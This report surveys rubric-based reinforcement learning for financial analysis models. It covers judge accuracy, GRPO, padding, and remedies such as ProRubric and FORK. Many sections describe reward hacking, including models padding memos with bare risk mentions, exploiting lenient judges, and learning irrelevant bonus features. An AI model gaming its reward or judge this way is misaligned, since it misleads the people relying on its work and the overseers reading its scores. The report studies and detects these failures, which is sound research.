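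GAUGE's citation gate initially flagged 77% of runs because it required every number in the memo to appear in a separate file of assumptions. This rule also caught rounded and derived figures. Lu and colleagues narrowed the gate to check only whether the cited cell exists and has content. It now catches invented references, but not references to real cells unrelated to the claim.

Professional work can also trigger gates because of its format. Real brokers' models often contain broken links to data terminals, and some combine several statements on one sheet, which the software misreads. Lu and colleagues kept the caps and required agents to use a standard layout. Developers applying similar gates to other work would first need to test them on good professional examples.

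### Why a hard cap weakens the training signal

A cap also removes the differences in reward between memos that fail. If three memos would have scored 0.45, 0.625 and 0.85 but all give the wrong leverage, each receives 0.40. If these three make up the whole group, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from them. This will happen most often early in training or on difficult companies. If the policy gets the leverage wrong in 80% of its memos, all eight memos in a group will fail about 17% of the time, even if the errors are independent.

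The developer could multiply a failing memo's score by 0.4 instead of capping it. The three memos would then receive 0.18, 0.25 and 0.34. No failing memo could score above 0.40, and the three would still have different scores. But when every memo in a group fails, GRPO cancels the common factor, so training would reinforce the best of the three, including its wrong leverage figure. A hard cap avoids this but also removes the chance to improve the rest of the memo.

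### When the expected value is out of date or wrong

A rubric can become outdated when filings change. If Norvane restated its EBITDA as €95 million, the correct leverage would become 2.6x, and a rubric that still required 2.5x could penalise a memo for using the latest accounts. NumTrace avoids this by using a fixed set of documents. In training, the developer could limit the policy's searches to documents available by the rubric's date or have software update the expected values.

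Some expected values are wrong from the start, as in three of the 45 expert rubrics that Lee and colleagues reviewed. An equity analyst who checked an early version of NumTrace found faults in 33 of 853 answer fields, although most were not in the value itself. The researchers fixed these faults. Expected values used as gates need more careful checking than ordinary criteria, because one error can cap a correct memo's score.

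Adjusted earnings are harder to check because more than one figure can be right. If Norvane's adjusted EBITDA of €125 million leaves out €25 million of restructuring costs, its leverage is 2.0x on that definition and 2.5x on reported EBITDA. Memo B's figure would be correct if the memo called it "net debt to adjusted EBITDA". As in FinAutoRubric, the criterion should accept either figure if the memo uses the matching definition, though the lender may still want to know why the company excludes those costs.

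Of the 216 rules behind NumTrace's reference answers, 194 are the researchers' own choices. For example, the answers to nine of the 12 questions about long-term debt include the part due within a year. A programmer who independently implemented the written rules got the same result for 443 of 444 sampled answers. This is good evidence that the rules are clear, but another analyst could reasonably choose different ones.

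### Correct figures that don't help the decision

A memo can correctly list the number of factories Norvane has and its revenue for each of the past ten years without helping a lender decide. These figures would pass all of NumTrace's checks, which would not detect that the memo omits the date the debt falls due.

Forecasts have no filing to check against. Comparing assumptions with the ranges professionals use can rule out extreme ones, and software can recalculate the results. For memo A, software can confirm that leverage would reach about 3.8x if Norvane's EBITDA fell by €35 million, but not that losing the largest customer would reduce EBITDA by that much.

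## What training on financial rubric scores has achieved

Three published experiments have trained models on financial rubric scores or something close to them. Lau and colleagues trained two small models on BankerToolBench's rubrics. *FinanceHarness* (Xiao, Han and colleagues, 2026) trained a system that researches and writes financial reports. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on selected attempts at GAUGE's valuation tasks.

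| Experiment | Training data | Source of the criteria | Method | Score before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lau and colleagues | 80 banking tasks | Bankers, starting from a model's drafts | Reinforcement learning on stored attempts | 0.03 to 0.14 out of 1, at best |
| Xiao and colleagues | 172 research questions | Language models | Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 32.4 to 32.8 out of 100 |
| Lu and colleagues | 146 selected attempts | Researchers' checks, with ranges from analysts' workbooks | Supervised fine-tuning | Down 0.8 out of 100, within the margin of error |

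Software and language-model judges produced all of these scores. We therefore don't know what finance professionals would think of the trained models' work.

### One training run, from request to update

Suppose a developer wants to train a model to value companies like Norvane, using a rubric as long as BankerToolBench's and 16 attempts per task. With Dr. GRPO, the variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, one round works like this:

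1. The policy receives the request and the files, and makes 16 separate attempts. Some end with a workbook and a memo, and others with nothing usable.
2. The judge opens the files and decides on about 150 criteria for each attempt, or 2,400 verdicts in total.
3. Software adds up the weights and subtracts the group's average. If the average is 0.06, an attempt that scores 0.22 has an advantage of +0.16.
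4. The update makes everything in that attempt more likely, including its tool calls, its code and any mistakes that the judge missed. It makes the attempts with below-average scores less likely.
5. After a batch of tasks, the changed policy makes new attempts, and the judge starts again.

In Lau and colleagues' tests, the judge Gandalf cost about $0.50 and took 406 seconds per task. At that price, judging 16 attempts at one task would cost about $8. Over 20 passes through 80 tasks, with 16 new attempts at each task every time, judging would cost about $12,800.

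Time is the bigger obstacle. Producing and grading 1,600 attempts on a server with eight H100 chips took about 35 hours for the 4-billion-parameter model and 177 hours for the 32-billion-parameter model. Generating and grading new attempts at the training tasks for each of 20 passes would have occupied that server for nearly four months with the larger model. Lau and colleagues therefore collected the attempts once, before training, and reused those from the training tasks in all 20 passes. The updates needed less than six hours of computing at the hardware's peak speed.

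This shortcut leaves out step 5, so the policy never gets feedback on what it has just learned. If training taught it to paste fixed numbers into spreadsheets, the judge would never score those new spreadsheets and so couldn't mark them down. The policy also has fewer chances to find outputs that the judge wrongly rewards.

### Training on bankers' rubrics

Lau and colleagues trained Qwen 3 models of 4 billion and 32 billion parameters, setting aside 20 randomly chosen tasks for testing. They used the rubric score as the only reward and compared Dr. GRPO with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). DPO pairs the best attempt at a task with the worst, and makes the model more likely to produce the best and less likely to produce the worst.

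On the test tasks, the smaller model's average score rose from 0.01 to 0.13 with Dr. GRPO and 0.11 with DPO. The larger model's rose from 0.03 to 0.12 with Dr. GRPO and 0.14 with DPO. Lau and colleagues describe the gains as up to 13-fold, but when the starting score is 0.01, even a small gain is a large multiple. On the benchmark's usual scale of 0 to 100, the best trained model scored 14 on these tasks. GPT-5.4 averaged 58 on the full benchmark, and the threshold for work that a banker might accept with light edits was 80.

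The models may have learned mainly to produce a usable file. Before training they often failed to do so, and more than half of the stored attempts scored exactly zero. If a model hands in a file in one attempt out of ten, and each file scores 0.13, its average score is 0.013. Handing in a file of the same quality every time would raise that average to 0.13 without any improvement in its financial analysis. Lau and colleagues found that the trained models called tools more often, which would fit this explanation, though better research would also require more tool calls.

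The developer could settle the question by training the same model with a reward of 1 for any file that opens and 0 otherwise, then grading the results with the bankers' rubrics. If this model also scored 0.13, the 150 criteria would have added nothing beyond a reward for delivering a file that opens. Comparing the average score of completed files before and after training would be easier and nearly as informative.

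The test set was also small, at 20 tasks, and the researchers may have fitted some of their choices to it. They tried several batch sizes and found that using the whole training set for each update gave the best test results. A third set of tasks would have shown whether that advantage holds beyond those 20 tasks.

Lau and colleagues inspected the trained models' attempts and reported no evidence of reward hacking. That is somewhat reassuring, but models that score 0.14 and learn only from stored attempts are unlikely to show much reward hacking. A stronger policy that makes new attempts throughout training would be a harder test. The experiment does show that bankers' rubrics can provide a usable training signal even for very weak models, which wasn't obvious given that over 85% of attempts scored below 0.1.

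### Training on machine-written criteria

Xiao and colleagues began with a much more capable system, the 27-billion-parameter model Qwen3.6-27B with a "harness" of tools for searching dated news articles, doing calculations, and valuing and comparing companies. They tested it on FinanceGym, a set of 400 research questions with 2,464 criteria. Language models wrote the questions and criteria, and experts from an outside supplier then marked which criteria a grader could feasibly apply. Some criteria concern facts available before a cutoff date, and others concern whether the system's report anticipated what happened afterwards.

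For training, the researchers generated 172 separate questions with criteria, with no human involvement. The reward combined two scores:

R = 0.6 × rubric score + 0.4 × general judge's score

The general judge rated whether the report was coherent and well supported, and how sensibly the system did its research. If both scores run from 0 to 1, a gain of 0.15 from the general judge offsets a loss of 0.10 on the rubric. If the judge favours polished writing, its higher score could therefore make up for missing content.

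| Version of the system | Overall | Facts before the cutoff | Later developments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with search only | 25.3 | 36.1 | 8.7 |
| Full harness, untrained | 32.4 | 45.7 | 11.8 |
| Full harness after GRPO | 32.8 | 46.2 | 12.1 |

Gemini 3.5 Flash scored the reports against the FinanceGym criteria. Training added 0.4 points, while the tools and workflows had already added 7.1. The standard error of the untrained system's score is 0.8 points, so the gain from training could easily be due to chance. A question-by-question comparison would be more precise, but the published figures don't include one. Xiao and colleagues call the training a refinement and don't make it a main result.

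The training set was small, the criteria were unchecked, and the reward included a second judge whose separate effect is unknown, so the result doesn't show that rubric training fails in finance. We can't tell whether the model needed better criteria or more data without repeating the run with 172 expert rubrics and everything else unchanged.

### Imitating selected valuations

Lu and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning. They had a model attempt valuations of companies from a separate training set, kept 146 attempts by rejection sampling (generating many attempts and discarding the weaker ones), and trained the model to imitate them. With this method, scores can determine which attempts are used for training, but the model doesn't learn from the rejected attempts or from how much better one attempt was than another.

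The valuation score rose by 8.4 points and the assumptions score fell by 4.9. The overall score changed by −0.8, with a confidence interval from −3.6 to +2.0. The gains came mostly from checks that compare a figure with the range professionals use.

One plausible explanation is that the model learned which numbers look normal without learning to derive them for a particular company. The tables of typical industry assumptions raised untrained agents' valuation-judgment score by 4.0 points, and they also helped mainly on these checks. Examples of worked valuations added only 1.0 point, which was not statistically significant. A reference table may therefore provide some of the improvement that fine-tuning achieved.

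A reward based on the overall score would have hidden this shift. A model can improve on figures that are easy to match while getting worse at the reasoning behind them, so developers need to track the parts of a rubric separately during training, especially those that cover how a figure was derived.

### Is a judge with 85% accuracy good enough?

Lau and colleagues argue that Gandalf is accurate enough for reinforcement learning because it agreed with bankers' final labels on 88.2% of criteria, above a threshold of about 85%. They take the threshold from *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026). Guzmán and Athalye also co-wrote BankerToolBench.

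The threshold comes from experiments on short Python programs. Plesner and colleagues used GRPO to train models on 374 programming problems, each with three automatic tests, and rewarded the share of tests that a program passed. This reward resembles a score on a rubric with three criteria. They reversed some test results at random during training, but used the correct results to evaluate the trained models on 90 other problems.

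Most of these runs reversed the results for a whole group of answers at once. With up to 15% of groups reversed, the best score stayed within 2 percentage points of the score without errors. In an expanded set of runs with one model, Qwen3 8B, the difference late in training was less than 1 point at error rates up to 20%, although the confidence intervals allow for larger losses.

Reversing a whole group does surprisingly little damage because of how GRPO works. If the judge reverses every verdict in a group, every advantage changes sign. When this happens with probability *p*, the average advantage is

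(1 − p)A + p(−A) = (1 − 2p)A

At a 15% error rate, the policy's average update is still 70% of what it would be with correct scores. The errors make learning slower and noisier, but they don't favour any particular kind of answer.

A judge applying a rubric is more likely to get individual verdicts wrong. Plesner and colleagues also tested this, with an error rate of 10%. The table shows the best share of tests passed during training:

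| What the errors affect | GLM4 9B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 90.5% | 90.1% |
| All verdicts in a group | 90.0% | 88.6% |
| One test, for every answer in a group | 89.1% | 89.3% |
| All verdicts on one answer | 86.6% | 86.4% |
| Individual verdicts | 87.5% | 85.4% |

Errors in individual verdicts lowered scores by 3.0 and 4.7 points, more than reversing whole groups did at the same rate. Several of these figures come from a single run, so the exact ranking of error types is uncertain. Still, the 85% threshold is based on one of the less harmful types.

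All of these errors were also random, and Plesner and colleagues drew new ones on each pass through the data, so a test that was wrong once would usually be right the next time. A mistaken expected value in a rubric stays wrong on every pass, and a judge that habitually accepts vague statements about risk will usually repeat that error.

Two Norvane memos could be identical except that one estimates how much the company would lose if its largest customer left, as the rubric requires, and the other only mentions the risk. That criterion carries 5 of the 40 points, so the first memo should score 0.125 higher.

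- If the judge gets this verdict wrong 15% of the time, at random and in both directions, the memo with the estimate still scores 0.0875 higher on average. Over many attempts, training will favour making the estimate.
- If the judge always accepts the bare mention, the two memos score the same every time. Training gives the policy no reason to do the extra work, however long it continues.

If the judge makes no other mistakes on the memo without the estimate, it is right on seven of the eight criteria, or 87.5%, which is above the supposed threshold. The judge that ranked memo B above memo A in the opening example was also right on 87.5% of its verdicts.

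Plesner and colleagues came closer to this situation when they replaced the automatic tests with language-model judges. Before training, Qwen3 8B passed 48.7% of tests. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, its pass rate peaked at 87.1%. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked early at 70.4% and then fell to 65.2%, but the reward from the judge kept rising, so the decline wasn't visible from the reward alone. They did only one run with each judge, and measured rewards on training problems but pass rates on other problems, so the experiment doesn't establish exactly what went wrong.

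The researchers write that they don't establish a threshold for accuracy or show that training withstands persistent biases, so Lau and colleagues' claim goes further than the evidence.

In the same validation, Gandalf also erred toward leniency, crediting 18.6% of the criteria that the work had failed and rejecting 6.7% of those it had met. For criteria about following instructions, it credited 39.6% of the failures. The validation used much better work than the small Qwen models produced. Gandalf must credit a smaller share of failures in very weak work, because otherwise far fewer attempts would have scored near zero. The measured rates are more relevant to a strong policy, whose mistakes are harder to spot. An accuracy of 88% could be good enough for training if the errors were random, but it could be inadequate if many of them rewarded the same fault.

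### Testing the judge before training

*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure for checking for such faults before training starts. The researchers work at the asset manager Vanguard, but they trained a model to rewrite search queries for general-knowledge questions, so their results are not evidence about financial analysis.

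Experts graded about 100 rewritten queries from 0 to 2 and explained their grades. The researchers had deliberately chosen a mix of good and bad rewrites, including some that merely copied the question. They turned the experts' explanations into four weighted criteria for a judge. Before training, they checked that the judge separated strong rewrites from weak ones and ranked them in the experts' order of preference. They then trained with GRPO, combining the judge's scores with an automatic measure of whether the search had found the answer.

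In this check, the researchers hid the experts' grades from the judge, but they drew the test cases from the same sample used to develop the criteria. New cases would better test how the judge handles unfamiliar answers.

Bankers could grade 100 investment memos written by the policy. The sample should include memos that name risks without estimating them, polished memos with a wrong figure, and plain memos with sound analysis. In a random sample, a fault that occurs in 3% of memos would appear about three times, too few to show how the judge treats it. Since GRPO compares attempts at the same task, the bankers should also rank several memos on the same company.

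Checking the judge's accuracy once before training may not be enough. Plesner and colleagues point out that this accuracy can change as the model improves, even if the judge stays the same, because it is grading different answers. Bankers would need to grade new memos at intervals during training.

Bansal and colleagues also measured the benefit of partial credit, which makes it less likely that every answer in a group gets the same reward and the policy learns nothing. With an all-or-nothing reward, a group size of *G* and a success rate of *p*, the chance of this is

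pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ

If eight attempts each have a 10% chance of success, the chance that all eight fail is 43%. In the paper's runs, rewards differed within only 6.5% of groups under the all-or-nothing reward, compared with 44% under the combined reward. The combined reward also improved search results by up to 6% on one measure and 6.7% on another. Neither measure relies on the judge that supplied part of the reward, a safeguard that the three finance experiments lack.

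Partial credit does not always distinguish between attempts when a model can barely do the task. Even with about 150 criteria per rubric, Lau and colleagues had to discard 20 of the 80 training tasks for their smaller model, and eight for the larger one, because all 16 attempts at each of those tasks had received the same score. Examples of completed work might help such a model more than a finer rubric would.

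### What AI companies have disclosed

Companies' production of bankers' rubrics is better documented than AI laboratories' use of them in training. According to Lau and colleagues, Handshake AI recruited bankers through its own network to write tasks and rubrics. The company has also produced many similar tasks that it keeps private, which it says it does to detect models that have overfitted to the public tasks and to update the benchmark. Lau and colleagues ask developers not to train on the public tasks.

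They also write that GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were the first leading models with public evidence of optimisation for investment banking. For GPT-5.4, they cite its system card, a document about its capabilities and safety, and for Claude Opus 4.6, a CNBC article whose headline is about Goldman Sachs using Claude to automate accounting and compliance roles. A bank's use of a model doesn't show how the developer trained it. Companies such as Handshake AI sell training data to AI laboratories, so it is reasonable to suspect, though not established, that the laboratories use finance professionals' criteria as rewards.

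BankerToolBench scores also can't confirm that newer models received special training for banking. GPT-5.4 scored 58.1, compared with 56.1 for GPT-5.2, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 53.2, compared with 52.3 for Claude Opus 4.5. General improvements could account for gains of that size, and if the newer models did receive such training, it helped little on these tasks.

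## Risk lists and padding written to satisfy the checklist

Memo A leaves out three of Norvane's risks and loses 9 of the 40 points. Adding the sentence "Norvane also faces refinancing, input-cost and regulatory risk" would recover all 9 and raise its score from 0.775 to 1, but the committee would learn almost nothing from it. Estimating the effect of losing the largest customer took far more work and earned only 5 points.

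That sentence is padding, because its purpose is to satisfy criteria and not to inform the decision. When every criterion has a positive weight, the value of an extra sentence is

expected gain = Σ wᵢ × (chance that the judge newly credits criterion *i*) / Σ wᵢ

Adding a sentence can't lower the rubric score unless the sentence undoes something the memo already had right, for example by contradicting the leverage figure. Training on such a score therefore favors a policy that keeps writing until it reaches the length limit.

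Risk sections are especially prone to padding because a bare warning is easy to write and almost never false. Every packaging company, for example, faces some regulatory risk. A useful assessment also needs the probability, size and timing of the loss. Suppose Norvane has a 20% chance of losing its largest customer, which would cut EBITDA by €35 million, and a 10% chance of a rule change that would cost €2 million. The expected losses are €7 million and €0.2 million, but the two risks look equal in a list with one line for each.

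### Risk factors in company filings

Listed US companies have a similar incentive to write about risks. Since 2005, the SEC has required their annual reports to describe the most significant ones. These warnings also protect the companies legally, because a court can dismiss a lawsuit over a failed forecast if meaningful warnings accompanied the forecast.

*Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?* (2018) examined which warnings pass review. It covered more than 500 court opinions from 1996 to 2015. Judges who found warnings inadequate most often said that the company had left out an important risk. Longer and less specific warnings were less likely to fail, although official guidance asks for short and specific ones. SEC staff were also less likely to object to risk sections that resembled those of other companies in the industry.

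These are correlations, and the court results cover only companies that shareholders had sued. But the incentive is much like the one a rubric creates, because reviewers look for omissions and rarely object to extra warnings.

Specific warnings seem more useful to investors. In *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures*, Hope, Hu and Lu (2016) measured the specificity of each risk section by counting its names, places, dates, amounts and percentages and dividing by its length. Share prices moved more, and trading volume was higher, around the filing of more specific reports. The researchers also found that the gap between Morgan Stanley analysts' optimistic and pessimistic valuations of a company reliably predicted the size of later price surprises only for companies with more specific risk sections.

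This supports criteria that require detail about the company. The count would be a poor reward because a policy could raise it by adding irrelevant names and dates.

### Preferred with the rubric and rejected without it

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a model trains on criteria that mostly add points. They used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions, with either GPT-4o mini or GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. GPT-OSS-120B was the stronger model and agreed with a panel of three leading models on 92% of criteria.

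Even with the stronger judge, the training reward diverged from the quality of the answers. The panel compared medical answers from before and after training. It preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% when it didn't. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

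The rubrics help explain this. About 90% of their weight was on criteria that rewarded an answer for including something, and less than 9% was on criteria that checked whether its content was correct or free of unwanted material. Training raised the share of criteria met in the first group from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share in the second group fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%.

No doctors compared the answers, so the panel's preference does not prove that the trained model was worse. Judges often favour longer answers, so a preference for the shorter ones is more convincing. However, the researchers had asked the panel to rate conciseness, which may have drawn its attention to length.

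### What a bare mention earns

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measured the incentive before any training took place. The researchers edited an untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions and recorded how each edit changed the reward:

| Edit to the answer | Change in reward, in points |
|---|---|
| Name a specific item without analysing it | +7.3 |
| Name only the general topic | −0.4 |
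| Recommend an unnecessary high-risk test | +0.3 |
| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 |
| Paraphrase without changing the meaning | About +1 |

An answer could therefore drop its most important advice, name one more item and still score higher. Adding correct, relevant material that no criterion asked for earned 22.7 points, and a bare mention earned 32% as much. In general dialogue, a bare mention earned 13% as much, and in writing and science the researchers detected no gain from one. The science criteria require steps such as deriving a result, so 195 of 300 bare mentions left the reward unchanged.

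Training a 4-billion-parameter model on the medical rubrics raised its rubric score on HealthBench from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on a separate set of doctors' criteria, which test whether the answer gets the main decision right for the user, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Answers became about four times as long. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with 10,900 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for the case, one of which was not to bury the advice to seek care.

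The researchers also scored how appropriate the answers were in the other fields, using prompts from each field. In science, where bare mentions earned no credit, the model added real but unnecessary material, and the score fell by 11.2 points. In writing, the score rose by 16.0 points, and the researchers don't know why.

A language model applied the doctors' criteria. Comparisons without a rubric depended heavily on which judge made them. Both judges preferred the untrained model in medicine, but in science one preferred it in 1% of pairs and the other in 90%, so the medical result is much stronger evidence than the scientific one.

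### Would the same happen in finance?

Neither study used financial tasks. The medical result is most likely to carry over to a finance rubric with these features:

- Most of the weight rewards including something.
- A bare mention satisfies many criteria, or the judge accepts one when the criterion requires more.
- Irrelevant or generic material costs nothing.
- Points for minor items can make up for a serious error.

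The Norvane rubric has all four, except in the criterion that asks for an estimate. Real finance rubrics are more mixed. A memo can't meet "states net debt to EBITDA as 2.5x" by only mentioning leverage, so criteria with expected values are closer to the science rubrics. Under those criteria, a policy is more likely to add tables of correct figures than empty warnings. GAUGE gives no credit for boilerplate risks, and PRBench has criteria that subtract points. The danger of padding is greatest in the risk section and in descriptions of strategy or competition, where a mention can easily pass for analysis.

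In PRBench, Akyürek and colleagues also found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-OSS 120B and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the longest answers, nearly twice the length of the best ones. On Scale AI's finance leaderboard, Claude and GPT-OSS each scored about 43.8% and Gemini 38.4%, compared with 51.3% for GPT-5. Kimi K2 Thinking scored 43.4% with much shorter answers than Claude's.

Long answers don't guarantee a high score on PRBench. But these models differ in ability as well as answer length, so the comparison doesn't show how padding would affect a single model's score. A developer could test this by adding generic risks to a model's existing answers and grading them again.

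### Requiring an estimated effect

The simplest remedy is to stop awarding points for merely mentioning a risk. If the refinancing, input-cost and regulatory criteria each required an estimate of the effect on Norvane, memo B would lose 9 points and fall from 0.625 to 0.40. Memo A would stay at 0.775, and its one-sentence list would receive no points.

The science results suggest that demanding criteria remove most of the reward for bare mentions. They don't stop a model from adding unnecessary analysis, and a judge may credit an answer that meets only part of a criterion. In the study by Mahmoud and colleagues, a third of the wrongly credited criteria had at least two requirements, of which the answer met only one. "Customer concentration identified and its earnings effect estimated" also has two requirements, so a judge could make the same error with it.

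PRBench requires each criterion to test a single thing, so this one would have to become two. Most of the weight should then go to the estimate, as with the refinancing criterion.

Requiring numbers also encourages a model to invent them. A made-up 10% fall in earnings could do more harm than a vague warning because it looks like the result of analysis. *How Causal Focus and Specificity in Risk Factor Disclosures Jointly Affect Investor Judgments* found in experiments that specific wording about a risk's causes made people more willing to invest, because the uncertainty seemed more knowable. A criterion should therefore require the calculation and its source as well as the result. For a risk that nobody can sensibly quantify, such as a law still in draft, it could accept an explanation of what the effect depends on.

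### Making criteria hold together

A rubric can also group related criteria and award a group's points only if the memo meets all of them. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* calls its version ProRubric. A language model sorts each rubric into two to five groups before training and adds a failure clause to each, such as "not met if the answer delays urgent care". If *Wₖ* is the total weight of group *k*, and *gₖ* is 1 when the memo meets every criterion in the group without triggering the clause and 0 otherwise, the reward is

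R = Σ Wₖgₖ / Σ Wₖ

The result depends on how the designer forms the groups. Two ways of dividing the eight Norvane criteria give very different scores, even without failure clauses:

| Groups | Memo A | Memo B |
|---|---|---|
| Figures, recommendation and sources (26 points); all four risks (14 points) | 0.65 | 0 |
| Cash flow, recommendation and sources (16 points); leverage and refinancing (13 points); the other three risks (11 points) | 0.40 | 0.40 |

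With the second grouping, memo A loses its credit for the correct leverage figure because it doesn't mention refinancing. A group should contain only criteria that are of little use without one another. Grouping also makes judge errors matter more. If a group has three criteria and the judge is right on each 90% of the time, it will get all three right only 73% of the time, assuming independent errors.

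In the medical experiment, ProRubric raised the score on doctors' criteria from 26.0 to 36.8 and the rubric score from 32.1 to 35.0. Grouping the original criteria without rewording them gave 34.9 on the doctors' criteria, so adding up separate verdicts seems to account for about a third of the fall from 54.1 to 26.0. Having the judge read the whole checklist and return one score gave 36.7, about the same as ProRubric, so the benefit doesn't depend on strict all-or-nothing groups.

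A length limit helped much less. Halving the maximum length made answers 42% shorter but raised the score on doctors' criteria by only about one point, and the shorter answers still focused on the wrong things.

ProRubric did not solve the problem. Its score remained well below the untrained model's, and its answers were still about three times as long. An answer that completes one group can still earn more by adding material for another.

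Imitating finished answers through supervised fine-tuning worked better on the target task. It brought the score on doctors' criteria to 66.3, with a rubric score about as high as ProRubric's, but the score on a test of graduate-level science fell from 41.1 to 36.0. For a bank with an archive of good memos, imitation may be a sensible first step before any training on a rubric.

### Subtracting points for padding

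One of PRBench's negative criteria deducts points from an answer that discusses Section 355 of the US tax code when that section is irrelevant to the question. Such criteria work for faults the rubric's author can predict, but nobody can list every irrelevant thing a model might add.

A general penalty has to exceed the points that the padding gains. If the Norvane rubric subtracted 3 points for "lists risks that would apply to any packaging company", a sentence naming three generic risks would still gain a net 6 points. Subtracting 3 points for each generic risk would cancel the gain, but the judge would then have to identify which risks are generic.

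*Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared several such changes on medical questions. The last column shows how often GPT-5.4, judging without a rubric, preferred the trained model to the untrained one. Precision is the share of an answer's statements that were both necessary and correct.

| Reward | Rubric coverage | Precision | Average length | Preferred to untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
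| None (untrained model) | 22.6% | 46.6% | 2,432 | – |
| Rubric coverage only | 35.7% | 25.5% | 9,195 | 3.1% |
| Heavier weights on criteria for things to avoid | 36.4% | 24.2% | 9,106 | 8.5% |
| Two extra criteria: everything is necessary, everything is correct | 37.6% | 27.6% | 8,457 | 4.3% |
| New criteria written during training | 38.7% | 26.8% | 8,736 | 10.6% |

None of these changes did much to shorten the answers. GRPO may explain part of this. If all 16 attempts at a question contain padding, they all fail the criterion against it, and the penalty cancels out when training subtracts the group's average. A yes-or-no criterion also gives no credit for reducing padding without eliminating it.

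### Rewarding precision as well as coverage

Ryu and colleagues' own method, FORK, measures how much of each answer is padding. It works in four steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into statements of about one sentence each.
2. For each criterion the answer meets, the judge identifies the statements that contributed. They share one credit equally, so five sentences making the same point get a fifth of a credit each.
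3. The judge sets a threshold, and a statement counts as necessary if its total credit reaches it. The judge also decides whether each statement is factually correct.
4. Precision is the share of statements that are both necessary and correct. The reward is the harmonic mean of precision *P* and rubric coverage *C*:

R = 2PC / (P + C)

Suppose memo A has a coverage of 0.775 and a precision of 0.9. Memo B has a coverage of 0.75 under the lenient judge, which accepts a bare mention of customer concentration, but its precision is only 0.4. The rewards are about 0.83 for memo A and 0.52 for memo B, so the memos differ by 0.31 in reward but only 0.025 in coverage.

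A simple average would be easier to exploit than the harmonic mean. A memo consisting only of "Net debt to EBITDA is 2.5x" has a coverage of 0.25 and a precision of 1. Its simple average is 0.625, higher than memo B's 0.575, but its harmonic mean is only 0.40. The same weakness appeared in training, where a simple average reduced coverage to 26.2%, compared with 32.5% for the harmonic mean.

On the medical questions, FORK raised precision to 53.2% and cut the average length to 3,533. In 68.0% of comparisons, GPT-5.4 preferred its answers to those of the untrained model. Coverage was 3.2 points lower than with the coverage-only reward, but a version that gave coverage somewhat more weight brought it back to 35.8%, with a precision of 49.0%.

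The preference figures are less reliable because they depend on the instructions given to the judge. When the researchers changed GPT-5.4's instructions for comparing answers, one variant of FORK's win rate rose from 20.7% to 88.6%. They left the coverage-only reward out of these results because its win rates were much lower, so we don't know how much its 3.1% would have changed. The changes in length and coverage don't depend on these instructions.

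FORK also doesn't penalize padding that satisfies a rubric criterion. If a criterion is "identifies regulatory risk", a stock sentence about regulation earns full credit and counts as necessary. FORK does penalize useful findings that the rubric's author missed. Suppose 18 of memo A's 20 sentences count as necessary, and the analyst adds two sentences explaining that the largest customer can cancel at a month's notice. If no criterion covers this, precision falls from 0.90 to 0.82 and the reward from 0.83 to 0.80.

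The judge needs several extra steps for every attempt, and its verdicts on necessity correlated at only 0.53 with those of stronger models. For a financial memo, it would also have to check statements against the filings.

### When a report has to be exhaustive

A due-diligence report sometimes has to list everything. If a buyer asks which of Norvane's 40 supply contracts let the customer leave after a change of ownership, the lawyer should report on all 40, even if only two have such a clause. Without the other 38 entries, the buyer can't tell whether anyone checked those contracts.

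FORK could penalise the complete list. If one criterion worth 5 of 40 points covers all the contracts, each entry gets a fortieth of a credit and may fall below the threshold. Suppose each version of the report has 20 other sentences, which all count and meet every other criterion:

| Report | Coverage | Precision | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists all 40 contracts | 1 | 20/60 = 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Lists only the two with the clause | 0.875 | 20/22 = 0.91 | 0.89 |

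A separate criterion for each contract would avoid this, because every entry would earn its own credit. The developer could also grade the list on completeness alone and apply the precision measure only to the main text.

The experiments show a similar loss on ResearchQA, a set of research questions where broad answers score well. FORK's coverage was 58.9%, compared with 64.4% for the coverage-only reward, though both beat the untrained model's 48.3%. ProRubric also scored about one to two points lower than ordinary rubric training on this test. Giving coverage more weight in FORK's formula doesn't always help. In medicine, a version that weighted it heavily had lower precision and slightly lower coverage than the moderate version.

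### Detecting padding during training

The edit test from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* is a sensible first check because it needs no training. For Norvane, a developer would make three separate edits to a sample of memos: add a generic risk, delete the estimate for the largest customer but still mention that customer, and add a correct but useless figure. If the first or third edit raises the score, or the second leaves it unchanged, the policy can exploit the scoring.

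Problems can also appear late in a run. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave a model a bonus for a feature known to be irrelevant, such as praising its own answer. In six of eight settings the model learned to exploit the bonus, starting between steps 68 and 478. It tended to start sooner when the feature already appeared more often in good answers than in bad ones. Good memos usually name several risks, so a policy might learn early to list risks just to earn reward.

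Mahmoud and colleagues track the judge's mistakes with what they call the exploitation rate. Every 25 training steps, they look at the criteria that the judge has newly credited:

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that the whole panel rejects / weight of all new credits

With GPT-4o mini as the judge, this rose from 39% to 65% in medicine, but with the stronger judge it stayed between 15% and 21%. In finance, bankers could recheck a sample of new credits instead of relying on a panel of models.

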